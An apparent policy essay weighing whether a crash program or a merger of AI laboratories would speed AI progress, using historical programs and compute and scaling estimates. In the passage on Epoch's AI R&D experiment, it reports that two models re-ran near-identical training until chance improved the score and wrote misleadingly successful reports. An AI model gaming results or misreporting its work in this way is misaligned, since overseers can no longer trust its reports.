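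The vehicle showed that the schedule was far ahead of the science. By 1987 it could follow a road at roughly 20 kilometers an hour, but changes in light and shadow could cause errors. DARPA soon gave up on it as a military product. Also in 1987, a new head of DARPA's computing office cut AI spending, and the program turned increasingly toward faster computers.

Levin and Maas say that DARPA had a very primitive understanding of what AGI would require and wrongly believed it was within reach. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in their 2002 book on the program, put more weight on coordination. They credit the program with significant advances in computing, but conclude that the shared goal of machine intelligence never made the separate research projects fit together. Better coordination probably would not have been enough, because a manager cannot deliver a vision system to the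 vehicle team on time if nobody knows how to build one.

The program did support useful work on parallel computers and speech recognition. DARPA-funded AI research also produced a planning tool that helped the military schedule transport during the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA officials later said the savings from this tool alone had repaid decades of spending on AI. Even if that is right, the tool was far from the general machine intelligence in the original plan.

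Japan put its core researchers in one institute, while DARPA gave contracts to many universities and companies under a common plan. Both programs fell short, so it is hard to blame either arrangement. But they are not independent tests, because both relied heavily on hand-written rules. If that approach could not produce general intelligence, no way of organizing the work would have succeeded.

Later progress came mostly from neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The idea was available in the 1980s, and by 1989 a small network was steering a van at Carnegie Mellon University, where DARPA funded driving research. But the breakthrough that convinced most researchers came in 2012, when three people at the University of Toronto trained a network called AlexNet on 1.2 million labeled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. It misidentified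 15 percent of test images, compared with 26 percent for the next-best entry in that year's competition.

A bigger budget in 1985 could not have produced that result. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, could perform at most 1.9 billion per second, so it would have needed more than eight years running continuously. The labeled photographs used for training did not exist yet, because they came from the internet. The graphics cards were cheap in 2012 because millions of people had bought earlier versions to play games, which no AI program had planned for.

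### The genome race

The Human Genome Project succeeded, but it is included here because it allows a comparison between competition and pooling. It began in 1990 as a public effort to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005. Laboratories in several countries divided the work and, from 1996, agreed to release new sequence within a day. The project took 13 years, and Levin and Maas put its cost at about $400 million a year in 2020 dollars.

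In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a private company, soon named Celera, would compete with the public Human Genome Project and sequence the human genome in three years for a few hundred million dollars. The public project then changed its plans twice in ten months.

| Plan | Target for a rough draft | Target for the finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None | 2005 |
| October 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
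| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| Actual date | June 2000 | April 2003 |

The timing suggests that competition brought the finished sequence forward by up to two years and the draft by up to a year and a half. These are upper limits because faster sequencing machines reached the market in the same period, and two leaders of the public project, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had proposed in 1995 to speed up the work by accepting a less exact result. Part of the gain also came from changing the goal, since the 2000 draft had many gaps. Celera's arrival may have mattered mainly because it persuaded funders to accept a plan they had been reluctant to adopt.

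The rivals depended on each other. Celera read enough DNA to cover the genome about five times, then added enough public data to cover it nearly three more times. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera could not have assembled its sequence without their data, but Celera's scientists disputed this. Celera's parent company made the new sequencing machines and sold them to the public laboratories too.

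Competition and pooling both contributed to this result, so it does not favor either on its own. A single merged project would have had no rival to hurry it, but without the public laboratories' shared data, Celera would have had to do much more sequencing itself. Competition also led to more pooling, because the public project responded to Celera by concentrating most of its work in five large centers.

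None of this required a new scientific idea. The basic method of reading DNA dated from 1977, and by the time Celera entered, researchers had sequenced yeast and several bacteria.

### Is the pattern only clear afterward?

All these cases seem to fit the rule that extra resources speed up a project once people know the remaining steps, and do much less before then. Efforts to grow penicillin, test atabrine and sequence the genome succeeded, while efforts to synthesize penicillin, cure cancer and build machine intelligence all required a step that nobody knew how to take.

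But it's easy to say which steps were known once the outcome is known. In the early 1940s many experts wrongly thought that synthesizing penicillin was more promising than growing it. According to Short, low yields and rising costs made the long-term prospects for growing the drug look doubtful, and this was the main reason for the synthesis program. Someone applying the rule then could reasonably have backed synthesis. DARPA's planners also had a detailed timetable, which shows that a list of steps can look complete when it isn't.

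Experts sometimes saw the problem in advance. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman warned before the National Cancer Act that an all-out search for a cure would be like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. But other respected scientists, including the cancer doctor Sidney Farber, said a cure was close, and Congress had no reliable way to tell who was right.

A stricter version of the rule would require that someone had already done the thing on a small scale. Mold had produced penicillin in a laboratory dish, and researchers had sequenced small genomes, but nobody had synthesized penicillin or built a machine with general intelligence. This version is easier to apply in advance, but it fails on the most famous case, the atomic bomb. Under it, Roosevelt should have waited to approve the expanded bomb program in 1941, because nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction.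 Los Alamos later made implosion work in about a year with very little theory to guide it.

A fair test of the rule would need forecasts made before each program began, for a large set of programs that included the forgotten ones. No one seems to have collected them. Until someone does, it is better to treat the rule as a matter of odds, with missing knowledge making success within a few years less likely but not impossible. On that view, OSRD was sensible to support both routes to penicillin, because it could not tell which would work. The troops got the drug from the route that many of the experts had doubted.

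## Is AI research at a stage where a crash program would help?

In 2020 Levin and Maas asked how to tell when a crash program would greatly speed up AI research. They thought AGI research was probably not yet at that stage, but that a few theoretical advances could bring it there suddenly. Some of the signs they proposed have since appeared, especially very heavy private spending. The most important sign still missing is an agreed description of the finished product.

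### Surface area and runway

Levin and Maas use "surface area" to mean how readily a problem divides into parts that many people can work on at once. When the surface area is large, teams can work on known sub-problems in parallel, so more funding speeds up progress. Hiring thousands more researchers does little when the surface area is small, because progress then depends on a sequence of breakthroughs by a few exceptional thinkers.

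Nuclear physics is an example of how the value of a crash program depends on the stage of the research. If the US government had devoted 40 percent of GDP to the field's military uses in 1932, the argument goes, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Chemists did not discover fission until 1938, so nobody could have known how to spend the money. By 1942 scientists had divided the problem into tasks such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives.

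A field is on the "runway" once researchers have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and a massive engineering project could finish the work within a few years. Levin and Maas considered three scenarios for AGI. In the one they thought most likely, a runway lay ahead, but researchers still had basic problems to solve first. In the second, AI was already on the runway in 2020 because making existing systems much larger would be enough. In the third, there would never be a runway because one last idea, needing few resources to apply, would suddenly turn existing systems into AGI. A huge project could not have helped much before then.

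Progress since 2020 doesn't settle whether AI research was ready for a crash program then. Companies made their systems much larger, but they also changed how they trained them, so the results can't show whether size alone would have been enough.

### Which signs have appeared?

Levin and Maas list six signs that a problem's surface area is growing. The last column of the table gives a rough judgment of each sign as of late 2026.

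| Sign | Why it matters | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known sub-problems | Teams can work on them separately | Partly present; no agreed list adds up to AGI |
| A known relation between resources and results | A sponsor can tell what to buy | Good for early training, weaker for final ability |
| Dependence on equipment | Money buys equipment more reliably than ideas | Present |
| Several approaches to each obstacle | One failure does not stop the work | Present, though the approaches may be similar |
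| Fast feedback | Researchers can test more ideas | Fast for small experiments, slow for the largest |
| Behavior of companies and governments | They may know things outsiders don't | Present |

Spending is the easiest change to measure. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, which Levin and Maas took as evidence that the people best placed to know did not think AGI was within reach. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the AI company Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023, and about half of the $80 billion a year that Levin and Maas estimated for a program as large, relative to the economy, as Apollo or the Manhattan Project.

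Heavy spending on computing power doesn't necessarily show that investors think AGI is near. Companies can sell the AI they already have, and part of that computing power serves customers, so they could spend heavily even if they thought AGI was decades away.

Current AI spending also makes a crash program harder to carry out. Levin and Maas define a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project as one with roughly 10 to 100 times the resources of existing efforts. Ten times Anthropic's computing bill would be $400 billion a year, and a hundred times would be $4 trillion, more than a tenth of the US economy. American spending on the atomic bomb rose about 120-fold when the crash program began. No government could multiply AI spending by that much today, because private investors have already supplied much of the increase.

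Levin and Maas also suggest watching for governments that become more nationalistic about AI. The official American calls for a new Manhattan Project fit that description. But Levin and Maas warn that governments can misjudge how close they are to their goal, as DARPA did with Strategic Computing.

### Why the precedents might carry over

Much of what AI companies need resembles what the Manhattan Project bought. Data centers, chips and power supplies require construction and manufacturing, the steady work Ord calls grind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists chip production and the expansion of the electricity grid among the possible limits on AI progress. A government could ease these limits by giving AI projects priority, as the United States did for the bomb.

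Larger training runs have also given predictable gains. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Researchers measure its errors with a number called loss, and lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, increased:

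loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

Under this rule, ten times the training compute multiplies loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. Groves had no such rule to plan with in 1942, when his scientists could estimate the material needed for a bomb only to within a factor of ten.

However, a lower loss does not guarantee a matching gain in useful ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of the models' abilities did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why. A sponsor can therefore predict a larger pretraining run's effect on loss better than its usefulness to users.

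### Better methods

Besides size, AI advances through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same ability with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that these methods improve efficiency about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years.

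Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, though the largest may have taken more.

Many of the gains come after pretraining, during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Radar Digital takes these comparisons from Kaplan's article. They are rough because the companies measure loss on different data.

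In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the same effect in models that anyone can download. Among models with equal loss, ability rose about half as fast as it did for the best downloadable models overall. Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining, though Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

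If methods matter this much, a crash program that only builds data centers would miss a large part of what drives AI progress. But researchers also need computing power to test their methods, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some methods show their value only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run but by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. A laboratory that can afford only small runs might discard such a method. This is the best argument that concentrating computing power could help researchers find new methods.

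### No agreed finish line

It was easy to tell whether a bomb had exploded or astronauts had landed on the Moon. Levin and Maas think a crash program for AGI would need a comparably clear goal, and there still isn't one. AGI would have to match people at far more tasks than anyone could test. Even narrower abilities are hard to track. METR's researchers found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

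An unclear goal slows a research program because the director has no firm basis for deciding which work to stop. Once NASA had chosen one route to the Moon, every center could check its plans against that choice. AI researchers who disagree about what intelligence requires would find it harder to choose a single approach.

A crash program doesn't always need a single finished product. The MIT Radiation Laboratory worked on more than 100 radar systems and kept improving them, though it had users who could say what they needed, such as pilots who had to find submarines. A government could similarly set narrower goals for AI, such as building a system that can do AI research by itself, since it might then speed up everything else.

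### Can computing power buy ideas?

If AI systems can do research, a crash program could use computing power to run more AI researchers as well as to train larger models. That would remove a limit on earlier crash programs, which could build factories much more easily than they could recruit brilliant scientists.

*When AI builds itself* argues that AI can already do much of the work of AI research. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, and AI is good at this. In one recurring test, Claude rewrites the code that trains a small model to make it run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

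A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A group of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) closed 97 percent in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

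The most impressive example comes from mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million since 2000. They proved that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", giving infinite speeds. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the agents ran on an unreleased model and a computer checked the proof. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, that is about 880,000 hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent.

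Who found the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* covers the dispute, and Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, notes that rumors about the proof's origins were circulating before the announcement. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI used its computing power to complete an approach that another group had found, which is closer to scale-up than to discovery. If OpenAI is right, the computing power also produced the idea. In either case, we can't tell how much the number of agents mattered, because there is no comparison with a smaller group.

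Epoch AI tested AI research itself and got a much weaker result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two AI models tried to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. Neither had seen the published method, which teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

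OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Epoch allowed for its slower training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups gave a misleading impression of success. Newer models that had learned about the human method during their own training still failed to match it, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

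The most likely reason for the difference is how easily someone can check the answer. A computer can verify a proof no matter how many attempts failed before it, but a training method can look good by luck, and checking it takes another training run. Thousands of agents searching for training methods could therefore produce thousands of false leads that someone would have to sort through. Scherer had seen military projects break down when managers faced too many alternatives. Anthropic similarly reports having more new ideas than it can pursue and too few people to review all the code its AI writes.

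The two tests also differed greatly in size. Epoch spent thousands of dollars on each model, tried one problem and used models that newer ones have surpassed. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast, so this failure is weak evidence of what AI will be able to do in a year or two.

Anthropic's data on research judgment are similarly mixed. In 129 cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Anthropic's best model in April 2026 suggested a better next step 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for its best model five months earlier. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the AI's suggestion was better only about 20 percent of the time. Another Claude model judged the answers.

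Speeding up one part of research speeds up the whole by much less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at a leading company 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Engineering is only part of the researchers' work, and experiments still need computing power, which AI agents also compete for. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), research driven by AI took up about 12 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026.

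More computing power can already produce new ideas in fields where a machine can easily check the answer. In research on AI training methods, it has so far led to faster testing and many small improvements, but there is little evidence that it has produced major new methods. A crash program that relied on AI systems to do the research would be a bet that this will soon change.

### What merging laboratories would change

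Competing AI laboratories already pursue different approaches in parallel. A merged project could keep separate teams, but its leaders might end lines of research that a rival would have continued, as managers often did after drug company mergers.

How much would be lost by merging the laboratories depends on how different they are. They all train large neural networks on text and then use reinforcement learning. If that general approach has a limit, they may all reach it together, and having several laboratories would offer little protection against that.

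Rivals produced different results on the Navier–Stokes problem, for example. OpenAI's proof involved an outside force acting on the fluid. In November, the mathematician Terence Tao described a proof for the case with no outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had released that month and made with a great deal of help from AI. A single project might have stopped after the first proof, but it might also have reached both sooner by combining the two groups' work.

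A merger would help mainly by letting laboratories exchange methods. Kaplan notes that they rarely share data on loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company hesitated before publishing its own figures because they would give competitors a clearer view of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their data, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

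Suppose one laboratory's methods need a third as much computing power as everyone else's. If methods improve sixfold a year, that laboratory is about seven months ahead. Sharing its methods would bring the other laboratories forward by seven months but would not advance the leader. A merged project would start ahead of today's leader only if the laboratories had each found different useful methods that worked together. That gain would come once, when they shared their methods, and would not by itself speed up later discoveries.

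Laboratories could also share methods without merging. METR studied an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of loss as quickly as possible. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup (METR 2026). Each contributor published the code for others to build on, and nobody directed the work. Developers later used one new method from the contest, the Muon optimizer, to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

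This is good evidence that shared information can speed up a dispersed effort, but the contest was unusually suited to sharing because it had one exact goal and each attempt took minutes. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which used a related contest to test AI agents, expresses no strong conviction that methods found this way will work at larger scale. Companies would also give up a commercial advantage by publishing their best methods.

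A national project could even reduce the flow of ideas. Wartime security rules kept OSRD's weapons divisions from sharing more than their work required. Levin and Maas warn that a race for AGI could change immigration, intellectual property and export rules in ways that disrupt research at companies and universities. Some of these researchers produce methods that the leading laboratories lack. The human method in Epoch's test, for example, came from a public paper.

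The closest case is Google's merger of its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. The combined laboratory released its Gemini models that December and remains among the leaders. But Google was also responding urgently to the success of ChatGPT and spending much more on AI, so the merger's contribution to its progress can't be separated from the effects of those changes.

### Other objections to the bomb analogy

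Critics have pointed out that AI research had an open culture, while the Manhattan Project was secret and centrally coordinated. The difference matters because pooling information saves little time when researchers already publish what they find. Levin and Maas accepted the difference in 2020 but replied that it might not last. They were partly right, since the leading companies now keep many of their methods secret. This secrecy increases what a merged project could gain by sharing what the companies know.

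Another objection is that the basic science of AGI was much less mature than nuclear physics was just before the Manhattan Project. Levin and Maas agreed with this too, and again replied that it could change. AI systems have since become far more capable, and the relation between computing power and loss is well established. But physicists in 1942 could explain why a bomb should work, whereas AI researchers have no comparable explanation for AGI. They can extend trends but can't say where the trends will lead.

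The Manhattan Project also moved scientists to a remote laboratory, which would be hard to do with researchers at competing companies. Levin and Maas argue that an AGI project would not need this. A government could fund private companies, even secretly, and spread the work over many places, because computing doesn't need facilities as concentrated as those for nuclear physics. That makes a crash program easier to start, but the companies might pool very little.

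Finally, a government might start too early. Levin and Maas reply that even if nine of ten crash programs for AGI were premature and only one succeeded, the possibility would be worth taking seriously. That is a good reason for other governments and safety researchers to watch for a runway, but a much weaker reason to expect any particular program to save time. If the one success saved five years, the ten programs would save an average of six months each, before counting any harm the failures did by drawing researchers and computing power away from better ideas.

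## How much time would pooling AI computing power save?

Merging the computing power of the leading AI companies would probably bring the largest training runs forward by about a year. Overall AI progress would gain less, perhaps five months plus whatever the extra experiments yielded, because much of that progress comes from better methods. The one-year figure comes from Berg and Ho, who estimated in July 2025 how large a training run a US national project could carry out by the end of 2027 and how much merging alone would contribute.

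### A national project with Apollo's budget

Berg and Ho started from the 0.8 percent of GDP that the government spent on NASA at Apollo's peak, or about $244 billion a year today. Their imagined project spends that much for three years, puts 80 percent of it into hardware, and gets 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year. They priced the hardware using the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar it costs. They assumed that the chips would run at 40 percent of their theoretical speed and that less precise arithmetic would double their output. If every chip worked on one model for 100 days, the total would be

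0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) × (2.44 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

A second calculation, which projected Nvidia's sales in the United States, gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10^29 operations. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10^29. That is about 10,000 times what OpenAI's GPT-4 took in 2023, and 500 times what Grok 3, the largest model at the time of their estimate, took.

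The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho did not expect power supply to be the main limit. Power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could legally put the project's orders first, as it did for the Manhattan Project.

They concluded that the run would come about two years early. That estimate depends on how fast training runs would have grown anyway. If they grew fourfold a year from Grok 3, which came out in February 2025, developers would reach 2 × 10^29 in the middle of 2029, a year and a half after the national project. At fivefold growth, Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2020, they would get there around the end of 2028, only a year after the project.

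The assumed budget is also high, since Apollo peaked at about 0.4 percent of GDP. Halving it would halve the size of the training run in the first calculation and reduce the time saved by about six months at fourfold annual growth. More importantly, the estimate assumes that one model uses every chip for 100 days, which leaves none for experiments or customers. Any company could train a much larger model by using all its own chips this way, so part of the two years saved comes from using the hardware differently rather than from pooling it.

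### Merging without new money

Berg and Ho's estimate for merging alone avoids that problem. It assumes that the project gets no extra electricity and devotes the same share of its chips to its largest run as before. Combining the existing hardware would still give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, which they valued at about a year. The arithmetic holds up. If training runs grow fourfold a year, a 4.5-fold increase is worth

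ln 4.5 / ln 4 ≈ 1.1 years.

Newer figures make the multiple somewhat smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American laboratories were using in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents:

| Laboratory | Estimate (millions) | 90% range (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
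| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI, which makes Grok | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Total | 6.13 | |

A merger of all five would have had 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. How many months of growth that equals depends on the growth rate used. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, but the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

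| Increase from merging | Months gained at 5× growth | At 4× growth | At 2.5× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times (Berg and Ho) | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| 3.5 times (December 2025) | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| 2.5 times (if one company held 40% of the total) | 7 | 8 | 12 |

The last row matters because the largest companies may pull away from the others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five laboratories together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI only 10 to 15 percent. But OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry. If two companies that together hold 20 percent quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, they will hold about 80 percent within five years. Some of this concentration happens through renting, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent an entire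 SpaceXAI data center with about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

The leading companies' computing power will probably grow more slowly once they have taken most of the available chips. Keeping up a fourfold yearly increase would then require investment to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion. If growth does slow, a merger would save more time, because reaching the same computing power without one would take longer.

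A government could also take chips from outside the leading laboratories. About 16 million H100 equivalents were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025, roughly nine times OpenAI's share. Even seizing all of them would have saved only 1.6 years at fourfold annual growth. The gain from any of these mergers would come only once, because the combined stock of chips would then grow no faster than the separate stocks would have. The project would stay about a year ahead of the old schedule.

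### Is the money already there?

Private companies have already invested more than Berg and Ho imagined a government spending. Total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, four times Berg and Ho's $244 billion. It equaled about 3 percent of US GDP, more than seven times the peak share of either the Manhattan Project or Apollo. These comparisons overstate AI investment a little, because some of the spending is outside the United States and some of the chips are used for other work, such as choosing advertisements. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) adds that part of the money goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity.

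The hardware is also ahead of Berg and Ho's forecast. If the five laboratories' computing power grew fourfold in 2026, as outside forecasts suggested for OpenAI and Anthropic, it would reach more than 24 million H100 equivalents by the end of that year. Berg and Ho expected their national project to have 27 million at the end of 2027.

Investors have therefore in effect supplied the money for a crash program, but they have divided it among competitors. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, a fifth of the national project's yearly budget. More public money would not necessarily add many chips soon. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026 because supply was tight. A government could still give one project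 priority for chips, but that would leave fewer for other users.

The US Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, pools the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific instruments and datasets on one platform. By July 2026, its partners had promised more than $800 million in computing credits, AI models, expertise and money, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The mission leaves the rival AI companies separate. The government supercomputers described in Myshatyn's *Genesis Mission* (2026) use about 230 megawatts, roughly an eighth of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

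### The giant runs that did not happen

The money and chips arrived, but the largest known training run has barely grown. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The run Berg and Ho described would be 400 times larger. If growth had continued at fourfold a year after Grok 3, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 operations by December 2026, ten times Grok 4.

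Companies usually keep these figures secret, so there may have been larger runs. But according to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing power it takes to train Claude.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers a better explanation for the gap than a shortage of hardware. Companies found that they could improve a model after pretraining by teaching it to reason, and for a time this gave similar gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. The hardware for larger runs already existed. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. Together those runs would use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, three times as many as Grok 4's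 training used.

Companies that chose not to spend all their computing power on one giant run might make the same choice after a merger, which weakens the argument for pooling. A merged project would save a year only if the size of the largest run was limiting progress.

For a giant run, Berg and Ho's estimate of two years still looks about right. Lee expected the largest single site at the end of 2027 to be capable of 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month, or about 1.6 × 10^28 operations in 100 days. That is a thirteenth of the national project's run, and closing the gap would take nearly two more years at fourfold annual growth. A company might close it sooner by linking several sites.

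### From computing power to progress

Even if a merged project did train larger models, a year of growth in computing power would bring less than a year of progress. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods multiply its effect by another six, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimate. The two together amount to 24-fold growth a year. Berg and Ho's 4.5-fold increase is then worth

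ln 4.5 / ln 24 ≈ 0.47 years,

or a little under six months. The 3.5-fold increase from the newer figures is worth a little under five. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better methods account for 60 to 80 percent of overall progress, which would make a year's growth in training compute worth roughly two and a half to five months.

These figures leave out the benefit of more computing power for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between computing power for training models, for experiments, and for running AI systems that do research, and a shortage of any of them can hold up progress. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its research and development computing power for experiments and other research, not for the final training of its models. A merged project would have more of all three kinds, so it might also find better methods sooner.

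Some of the work would still have to happen in order. Berg and Ho point out that developers make test runs before a very large one to reduce the risk of failure. They add that GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than OpenAI expected, perhaps partly for this reason. Suppose developers would not risk making a run more than ten times larger than the last. Going from Grok 4 to 2 × 10^29 would then take three successive runs. At 100 days each, they would take ten months, plus any time spent studying the results, however many chips the project owned.

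Customers use much of the computing power too. OpenAI divided its supply about evenly between customers and research in 2025. A national project that stopped serving OpenAI's customers could double the amount available for research, which is equal to six months of growth if computing power grows fourfold a year. It would gain less from Anthropic's chips, because less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. These gains would come from dropping customers, whose payments help to buy the chips, and a single company could do the same without merging.

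A proposal to slow AI down provides a rough check on these figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests limiting research that makes AI more capable to 15 percent of each company's computing power. The share is 64 percent in the paper's example of a company today, so the limit would cut it by a factor of about four. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, though they call the estimate rough. If the effect is similar in reverse, quadrupling research computing power would save about a year. That is more than the five months from larger training runs alone, but losing resources may slow a project more than gaining them speeds it up.

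### Can chips replace researchers?

A government could pool chips without pooling the people who use them, for example by building one huge cluster. How much this would help depends on whether computing power can replace researchers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

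They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how much more computing power per employee a company uses when wages rise relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, chips and researchers can largely replace each other. If it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other, and at zero a project needs them in fixed proportions.

The first model uses total research computing power and gives σ = 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The second model is based on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI model. These experiments became more expensive as AI models grew, and the estimate of σ is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

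Suppose a project gets five times as much computing power but no more researchers, and the formula gives the two inputs equal weight. Its research effort then rises to 2.7 times its original level if σ = 2.58, but does not rise at all if σ = 0.

Merging whole laboratories avoids part of this problem because it combines their researchers as well as their chips. But under the second model, the merged project still has to choose between larger models and faster research into methods. If it trains models five times larger, each near-full-size experiment uses five times as much computing power, so it can run no more of them than one laboratory could before.

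Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training did, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. When they calculated computing prices differently, the first estimate of σ fell to 0.89, below the dividing line.

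AI systems could make up for a shortage of researchers by doing the work themselves, but only to the extent that they can do all of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit for the case in which research tasks cannot easily replace one another. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited computing power multiplies what the human researchers could do alone by at most

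1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

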